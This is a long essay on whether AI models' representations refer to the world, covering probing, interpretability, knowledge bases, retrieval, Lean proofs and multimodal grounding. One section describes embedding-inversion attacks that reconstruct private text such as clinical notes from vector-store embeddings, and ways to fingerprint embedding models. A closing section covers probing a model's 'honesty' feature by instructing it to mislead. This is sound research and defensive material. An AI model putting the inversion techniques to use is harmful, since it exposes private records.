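Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. A positive score means the property is present. For example, with two activations, weights of 3 and −1, and a constant of −2, the activations (2, 1) score 3 and the activations (1, 4) score −3. The calculation is the same for real layers, which have thousands of activations.

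A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent what the researchers are looking for. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe trained to detect politicians may instead detect people, or politics, unless the researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself. For example, a large network could learn to reconstruct a chess position from a list of moves, so its success would not show that the list contains a representation of the board. A linear probe is less open to this objection because it can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add the results.

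Even when information is present in a model's activations, the model may not use it. A computer's fan noise indicates how hard the processor is working, but the programs running on it don't use the noise. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic identified and altered representations of individual concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. A layer can represent more properties than it has numbers by overlapping their representations. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the layer's activations from a few features chosen from a very large set. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about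 its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge itself.

This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not what it does at its usual strength. Most theories of reference require a state to carry information about the thing it represents, and this feature carries information about one particular bridge, though it might respond the same way to a perfect replica. The model had also learned from images, so the result provides little evidence about models trained only on text.

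### Colours, places, programs and a board game

Most early experiments used models trained only on text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models arrange colour terms with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to estimate the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures from their names.

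Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid only before and after each program ran, but a probe could recover much of what happened in between from the model's activations. To check that the probe wasn't computing this by itself, they changed the meanings of the instructions and trained a new probe to find the positions that would result. The new probe did worse, which suggests that the activations fitted the original meanings better.

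These results are about structure, such as the distances between the world's cities, which would be the same on a map with east and west swapped. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe places east and west correctly because it was trained on the real coordinates of some places.

The best-known early result concerns Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to output legal moves, even in the quarter of all possible games that begin with an opening excluded from its training data.

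Linear probes for black and white discs had high error rates, but probes that were small neural networks identified the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. It was unclear how much of this accuracy came from the model's representations and how much from computation in the probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and these were almost perfectly accurate.

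Both teams also changed the activations that represented a disc, for example from black to white, and the model then output moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This shows that the model used its representation of the board. It is better evidence than the Golden Gate experiment because the researchers could predict which moves should become legal.

The lists of moves still don't determine which square is which. On a real board, letters name the columns and numbers name the rows. Someone who swapped the two would lay out every game as a mirror image and find the same moves legal. A model trained only on the moves has no information about which layout is correct.

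Models can learn this much structure from text because words for similar things tend to appear in similar sentences. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain this mathematically. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context, which is a sequence of words that comes before another word. An entry is 1 if the row's word follows the column's context somewhere in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

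Suppose the words are "dog", "shark", "apple" and "tulip". If only the first two follow "The organism that hunts in groups is", that column becomes 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5. The column for "The organism that uses sunlight for food is" has the opposite signs. Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into patterns in order of importance. The most important pattern here separates animals from plants, and in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's larger example the next one separates mammals from other animals.

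Under idealised conditions, a model trained to predict the next word develops embeddings with the same patterns, and it learns the most important patterns first. One condition is that each embedding has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, which isn't true of real models. This account explains how a model can learn to group animals together, but it uses only which words follow which, so it doesn't explain what would connect the group with actual animals.

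### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to support their view that understanding consists of grasping connections. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways in which one thing or property can appear, as the Golden Gate feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also connects features to each other in ways that match the facts. For example, weights connecting the Golden Gate feature to a San Francisco feature can store the bridge's location. Othello-GPT's record of the board is a more demanding case because the model has to update it after every move.

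Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. The main example is a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than a full turn. They trained the model on some of the possible sums, which it at first only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

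Nanda and colleagues found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles. It added two angles using the formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for sines. It then gave each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This is 1, its maximum, when c is correct. The number k is how many times the angle goes round the circle for each full turn of the clock. A single value of k doesn't separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones, but several values together do. Here are some scores for 55 + 71, with two values of k chosen for illustration:

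| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The model combined five values. By switching off parts of the network at different stages of training, the researchers showed that this method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. They had added a penalty for large weights, which caused training to remove the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as this happened.

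The model clearly learned a rule about structure. Its answers, like the theorems about primes, would still be correct if every numeral stood for double its usual value. A similar ambiguity would matter more for a model of dogs or bridges.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Models can also predict very well without learning the rule behind what they predict. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

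F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton discovered. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. When they used software to find a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got nonsensical formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance. The software found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

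A light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, so the model may have failed because the mass that Newton's formula requires can't be inferred from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two correct force values from each test system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it didn't recover the law either. Both models had learned the structure of the orbits but not that of the forces that explain them.

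Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on 100 examples, and checked whether the models assigned the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, scored 0.70. An identical network with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71. The earlier training did raise the scores of other types of network. The trained models also tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves.

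This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that Othello-GPT used a representation of the board to choose legal moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would use such a representation to learn a new task. A student may use a formula correctly in an exam but not think of it when the same problem comes up at work. But if understanding includes being able to apply knowledge to new tasks, successful probes and interventions on the original task are not enough to show that a model understands.

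Beckmann and Queloz accept that models often rely on many shortcuts at once. Othello-GPT has rules for particular squares, and some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late in the game. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. It gets the correct answer, 95, but a person wouldn't normally get it that way.

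This mixture of mechanisms can also prevent a good rule from determining a model's answer. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that checks whether an argument is logically valid, and others that respond to whether its content is plausible. A model may then reject a valid argument because it contains an absurd premise, such as "All vegetations are institutions." People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. They conclude that models have forms of understanding, but that correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

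### Flowers without scent

Board games and arithmetic have little to do with the senses, so they are favourable cases for a model trained only on text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 ordinary words, which people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales were general, such as how pleasant or concrete something is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of different body parts.

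Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions the people had received. They tested whether a model's ratings matched one person's ratings less closely than another person's ratings did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence of this, so higher numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
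|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did not match people on any scale for the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues also compared how each model and each person grouped the words. On this measure, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though people experience both pasta and roses partly by smell. The models again did best on the general scales. The gap for movement might mean that bodily experience is necessary, but Xu and colleagues suggest that people may also write less about movement, in which case more detailed writing might narrow the gap.

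GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. This suggests that images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways. GPT-4's taste ratings were also much closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, even though taste has almost no connection with vision in people's ratings.

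The experiment shows that these text-only models lacked some of the structure it tested for, but it doesn't show that their words failed to refer. Someone born without a sense of smell might rate "rose" differently from other people and still use the word to refer to roses.

The models in that study are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 words. The researchers checked another model's sorting against people's, then used that model to sort the answers into categories such as feelings, social life and associations with other words. The tested models gave far more associations with other words, and fewer feelings, than people did.

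One experiment measured whether models and people used the same categories for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

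The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the figures for people come from comparing the averages of two groups, in which individual quirks cancel out. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people, so a better benchmark might be how well one person's answers match a group's. Xu and colleagues made their main comparison between individuals for this reason.

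When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. In two small Gemma models, they found features that tracked people's ratings. Strengthening a feature related to social life made one model list more social properties. So the models had much of the information but used it less than people do when not directly asked for it. This is evidence about how models use the structure they have learned, but it does not settle whether their words refer to things in the world.

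### Which word goes with which thing

Experiments on how children learn words come closer to testing reference. A child who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "Look at the dax!" usually assumes that the dax is the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models could learn it from text alone by training 45 small models on about four million words that American adults had said to children.

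The main test used familiar words. A model read, for example, "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a", and Cacioli measured the probability of each noun as the next word. The sentence naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on model size and length of training, whereas mutual exclusivity would make it less likely. Better models showed a smaller effect, but it never reversed.

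In another test, models sometimes seemed to choose an invented word like "dax" by exclusion, but they chose such words more often when the text mentioned no familiar object to exclude. Cacioli concluded that the models were responding to similarity between the embeddings of the invented words.

The training text helps to explain these results. Adults repeat themselves to children ("That's a ball. See the ball?"), and a noun from the test recurred within three sentences 36 per cent of the time. Only 524 of the 893,989 sentences contained two of the test nouns. Cacioli suggests that a learner may need actual objects to match with words. But the models may have failed because the text rarely contrasted one object with another, and books or instructions might supply more contrasts. The largest model had only 33.5 million weights, so the result may not apply to current chatbots. These models failed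 to learn one method of working out what a word refers to, but whether they could learn reference in another way remains open.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts also include notes about what was happening, which gave the models something to match the spoken words to. They gave each word two unrelated token numbers, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were initially as different as "book" and "horse", and it could connect them only by learning from the transcripts.

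Wu and colleagues tested whether a note that mentioned a book made the spoken word "book" easier to predict than a note that mentioned something else, such as a toy. They used surprisal, which is −log P for a word with probability P and is higher for less expected words. They averaged the difference in surprisal between the two kinds of note over 100 nouns. In transformers, the advantage of the matching note grew throughout training. Early on, it was largest for words that often appeared in both notes and speech, but this relationship later weakened while the advantage kept growing. The models had therefore learned more than which pairs of tokens occur together.

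Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads carried information from the noun in the note to the position where the model predicted the spoken word. The model used this information, since switching the heads off late in training raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76.

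In this version of the experiment, the model's surroundings were still text, and Wu and colleagues accept that it can be seen as a study of how symbols become connected to other symbols. The result is evidence of structure, but a bilingual dictionary also connects symbols to symbols. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them, using a vision network trained only on images. The right photograph again made the right word easier to predict, though by less than in the text version. Switching off the heads that connected the object's part of the picture to the word again made prediction worse.

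The photographs bring the experiment closer to reference because light from real objects produced them. Floridi and colleagues are not persuaded by causal evidence about the inside of models, which they call only "a more complex and layered form of circumvention". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether the connection between words and objects amounts to reference depends on why training preserved it. The people who answered questions about the photographs could see them, so their words depended on what the pictures showed, and a model that tracked the objects could predict those words better. This is some reason to think the heads have the function of connecting words with the objects in the pictures. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that learning from captioned pictures was enough for CLIP.

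## Systems that reason over stored representations

The models in those experiments store what they have learned in their weights, where researchers have to search for it. The builders of older AI systems wrote the knowledge themselves in a knowledge base, a collection of facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions. Anyone can read the entries, so a reader may wrongly assume that the program knows everything the reader finds there.

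### Five lines about a blood thinner

The case for this approach goes back to Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and turns those expressions into new ones. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". In their explanation, quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, "necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence.

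The hypothesis is a stronger claim under some definitions of "symbol" than under others. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out that if single bits count, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that a digital computer could be intelligent. Newell and Simon meant symbols that stand for things. By their definition, an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Language models are some evidence that intelligence doesn't need such symbols, since they solve hard problems with lists of numbers that nobody chose to stand for anything. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that some of those numbers may work as symbols anyway.

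Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to build intelligence out of written facts. Lenat's team entered common sense by hand in a logical language, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they die, and the collection grew to millions of statements. In a well-known story, Cyc had an entry saying that people have no electrical parts, and then received a description of a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It inferred that Fred had electrical parts while he was shaving, and output a question about whether he was still a person. The inference followed from the entries, but Cyc's rules about the word "person" contained far less than the word suggested to human readers.

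The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such words in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", calling them wishful mnemonics. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that these are names, such as UNDERSTAND, GOAL and KNOW, that programmers give to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. McDermott advised calling a part something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

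The same test works on a knowledge base. The first column of this table has five lines that a hospital might use. The second replaces every name with a code, and the third gives the codes a different reading.

| Original | With codes | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| blood_thinner(warfarin) | R1(c1) | The trombone is a loud instrument |
| takes(maria, warfarin) | R2(c2, c1) | Oskar plays the trombone |
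| has_surgery(maria, tuesday) | R3(c2, c3) | Oskar practises on Thursday |
| If takes(x, y) and blood_thinner(y), then bleeds_easily(x) | If R2(x, y) and R1(y), then R4(x) | Anyone who plays a loud instrument is noisy |
| If bleeds_easily(x) and has_surgery(x, d), then warn_surgeon(x, d) | If R4(x) and R3(x, d), then R5(x, d) | If a noisy person practises on a certain day, warn the neighbours about that day |

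With the codes, the program still derives R4(c2) and then R5(c2, c3), which correspond to its earlier conclusions that Maria bleeds easily and that someone should warn her surgeon about Tuesday. The codes preserve everything the program used. A nurse could no longer interpret the lines using knowledge of what blood is and why a surgeon would care, but that knowledge was never in the file.

A much larger knowledge base would rule out the trombone as its subject, because few subjects fit millions of rules, just as few keys fit a long coded message. But only a reader who knew about medicine would notice that the rules fitted it, and Putnam's shuffled interpretations would still be possible.

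The test has limits too. Neurons have no names on them either, so meaningless-looking codes don't show that the program's states are about nothing. The test only removes a bad reason for thinking they are about something. There would be a better reason if the hospital had connected R2 to a barcode scanner on the drug cabinet and R5 to the surgeon's pager. The program's behaviour would then depend on actual boxes of warfarin, as Newell and Simon's definition requires, whatever anyone called the codes.

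An essay on Read the Sequences that cites McDermott's paper suggests asking how one would regenerate a deleted thought. The program could again derive the conclusion that Maria bleeds easily, but it could not recover the line about warfarin. A doctor could rediscover that fact by testing patients' blood.

### How a vector store finds a passage

Writing facts by hand is slow, and most organisations already have their knowledge in documents. Many current systems therefore keep embeddings of the documents in a vector store and look up relevant passages when a user asks something. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, describe the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

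1. A program divides the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers.
2. The store keeps each list with an index number that leads back to the passage.
3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers.
4. The store compares this list with the stored ones, usually by cosine, and returns the closest, perhaps 50.
5. In many systems a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage, picks the best three or five.
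6. A language model receives those passages along with the question and writes the answer.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and "When does the pool open?" became (0.8, 0.6). A passage on opening hours is at (0.6, 0.8), one on swimming lessons at (1, 0) and one on parking at (−0.6, 0.8). All these lists have length 1, so the cosine of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the question and the opening hours, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The passage on lessons scores 0.8 and the one on parking 0, so the store returns the opening hours first, without checking whether that passage answers the question.

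An outside service can compare embeddings without the text they came from, so a company can send it only the embeddings. This seems to protect private documents, since a person can't read the text from a list of numbers.

### Getting the words back

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that the protection is weak. They trained one network to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. In each of up to 50 rounds, the system embeds the current guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and uses the difference to edit the wording. For 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 rounds, tracking several candidate guesses at once, the system recovered 92 per cent of the passages exactly.

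Longer texts were harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the method recovered 61 per cent of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8 per cent of texts of about 81 tokens. Inexact reconstructions can still reveal much of a text. From embeddings of short clinical notes, in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones, the method recovered 89 per cent of full names. One reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but kept the detail that the infant was on a breathing tube.

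In November 2026 Elaasar and Lopes, in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalisation, it recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related requests, 24.5 per cent of general ones and 9.8 per cent of computer code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. These figures are lower than 92 per cent partly because the attack used only five rounds and one candidate at a time. With the same settings, it recovered fewer texts in every category from GTR, the model behind the 92 per cent figure, than from OpenAI's model, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

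Elaasar and Lopes also didn't test how much of the text the attack could have recovered without the embedding. Many health questions start with "What are the symptoms of", so a network trained on many questions can predict those words without it.

Newer attacks need less preparation. Zero2Text, one of the attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues survey, needs no stolen examples, only the ability to send texts to the embedding model and see the embeddings it produces. But every attack in the survey needs either access to the model or some leaked texts with their embeddings, so none can recover text from embeddings alone. Raelijohn and colleagues also show that an outsider with a list of candidate models can often work out which one a system uses by seeing which documents it returns. Odd queries, such as "Short answer only" or a row of random letters, are especially useful because different models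 return different documents for them.

Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings may defend against reconstruction. The noise made search results only about 2 per cent worse, but reduced the reconstruction score to 13 per cent of its original level. Recovering the exact wording seems to depend on fine differences between the numbers, which are mostly unnecessary for finding similar passages.

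An attack can recover the words of a text without recovering their meaning. Suppose far more text in Linear A, an undeciphered script, had survived, and someone used it to train an embedding model and an attack that recovers text from the embeddings. The attack might restore every sign on a tablet, but scholars would be no closer to reading it. A thief who recovers a clinical note can use it only because they read English and know what a breathing tube is.

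Stored representations can miss differences in meaning that are plain in the text. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated a test that uses pairs of documents differing only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two questions, and a system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and most systems in the original test did no better. Newer systems have improved, and the best were language models that read the whole list of documents and reorder it, but they were still worse than people.

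An embedding can encode negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match text with images and found that adding "not" moved the text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31 per cent of its length. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in models for text and sound, negating a query moved its embedding only 30 per cent as far as changing the query's subject did. A search for recordings without a certain sound could therefore return recordings of that sound. Because cosine similarity scores negation like a small change of topic, a system needs a different rule for comparing embeddings to handle "not" correctly.

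### What a proof checker checks

In machine-checked mathematics, the rule for reading the string is exact. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms, so an accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true. It doesn't show that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

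Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, although no proof of it could pass. Leaving out a single condition can also make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The theorem requires the set to be non-empty, because an empty set has no point at which the function could reach one. In a pilot study, 19 per cent of a leading AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

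People discover these mistakes when they try to prove the statement, but a mistranslation that happens to be true is harder to catch. For example, "Every prime number divisible by 6 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof. The problem is obvious in that sentence, but conditions that nothing satisfies can be hard to notice in a long series of definitions. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI translator that describe this as the most common failure. Under these instructions, the translator should leave a proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement to complete it.

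Sometimes the formal statement covers less than the paper's. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper.

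A formal statement that covers only part of a result can still be enough to settle a conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers that OpenAI released in December on spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. The Lean proof establishes that at least one such space exists, which refutes a famous conjecture. Lean did not check the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.

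Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The blog Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and that its author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, because a mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

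A checked proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof.

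Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. One estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is true, and they don't say the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results has to check it separately. The researchers also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

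Better checkers would not close this gap, because the file doesn't contain what the mathematician meant. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the intended meaning.

### Cameras, robots and test tubes

A string and a competent reader are enough for a theorem, but facts about the world change. If Maria stops taking warfarin and nobody updates the hospital's file, the program will keep warning her surgeon about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date, and his robots moved around and avoided danger with very little stored knowledge. Sensors would let a program notice that a stored fact had become false.

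A model that takes pictures as input doesn't necessarily use them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that models which take both pictures and text fail simple visual questions and often answer without using the picture. Similarly, models that take sound use the transcript to answer questions about a voice. Extra reasoning may not help much with visual mistakes, because a model can't recover details that its encoding of the picture has lost, such as which of two lines is longer.

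To measure how much models rely on pictures and how much on text, Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would give more weight to whichever was more reliable. The models also shifted toward the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82 per cent as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers simply copied the text.

Robot controllers sometimes did not use the instruction. When only the instruction identified the task, one controller did the correct task in 97 per cent of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, it never followed a changed instruction, and a second controller followed it in 28 per cent of trials. Training seems to have kept only the connections needed for success. That fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that grounding depends on what a system's training rewarded, and not just on whether it has a camera.

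Laboratory tests can connect a system's output with the world even if the system has no senses. Suppose a language model designs a new protein to bind to a target, and writes the design as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Laboratory workers can make the protein and test whether it binds. If specialised biology software helped to choose the design, a success wouldn't be due to the language model alone.

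Whether a protein binds doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so testing for binding is a better check on the model's output than human ratings. People learn from the test whether a design is good, but the test itself doesn't change the model. On a selection-based theory, the model's states would gain a connection to proteins only if later training used the results.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system can get such feedback without a body. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes, and learning from experience. In their view, language models can predict without grounding, but the other three abilities require it. A goal requires some states of the world to count as better than others, and a system learns about causes by acting and seeing what happens. But the environment can be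 digital, as long as it has consistent rules and responds to what the system does.

Their example is a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code, write small programs, see what earned the most, and do more of that. A person would help by moving money and getting past bot checks, but would only follow the model's instructions.

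The argument that the agent doesn't need a body is convincing, since deleting a file and seeing that it has gone doesn't require arms. It is less clear how many words this kind of grounding can give meaning to. An agent that works only online deals directly with files, prices and error messages, but not with horses or rain. Harnad would ask whether "file", "price" and "error" are enough to define the other words in the dictionary, and they probably aren't. Searle's answer to the robot reply, that signals from a camera are only more symbols, would also apply to error messages. The conclusion also depends on the four-part definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes finding one's way across a room won't accept that the agent is fully intelligent.

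### A feature called "honesty"

People who inspect AI systems face McDermott's problem in reverse order. His programmers chose a name and then wrote the code, whereas an inspector finds a pattern in a trained model's activations, looks at the texts that make it active, and then gives it a label such as "honesty". The model's calculations don't use the label, so changing it to "F2718" would not affect the output. The pattern may have content of its own, but the label has only the derived meaning that the inspector gives it.

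The first thing to look for is evidence against other labels that fit the same examples. Honest statements are usually true, so a feature that responds to them may be tracking truth. It may also be responding to phrases that people use when they talk about honesty. An inspector can separate these possibilities by choosing texts on which the labels disagree:

| What a witness in the text does | "Honest speaker" | "True statement" | "Talk of honesty" |
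|---|---|---|---|
| Says what she believes, and is right | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Sincerely repeats a mistake | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Tries to lie, but happens to say something true | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Lies, and adds "to be honest" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

It helps if someone who hasn't seen the original examples makes the predictions, using only the label and new texts. Otherwise the inspector may unknowingly choose the cases that fit.

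Even a feature that passes this test might only track whether characters in a text are honest. Novelists also keep track of this, and it is little evidence of their own honesty. To test whether the feature tracks the model's own honesty, researchers could instruct the model to mislead the user on questions it normally answers correctly, then compare those answers with its honest mistakes. Both kinds of answer are false, but a feature for the model's own honesty should differ between them.

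Changing the feature's strength provides further evidence about whether its label is right, if the change stays within the range that occurs in ordinary use. Weakening an honesty feature should make the model mislead people more often without changing its knowledge or tone. If the model answers simple factual questions less accurately, or only becomes less formal, the label is wrong or too narrow.

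Some researchers now use a second model to write the descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains one model to describe another's activations in words, partly by having it reconstruct the original text in response to the question "What does this representation encode?" The paper aims to reduce hallucinations, which are also a risk in the attacks on embeddings. A model that writes fluent English can produce a plausible description from its training on English, whatever activations it receives. One check is to give it activations from an unrelated text. If it still writes "honesty", the word came from the describing model and not from the activations.

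Where this evidence is missing, an inspector can still record the feature's observed behavior. The label "active when a character in a story tells the truth" is much easier to test than "honesty".
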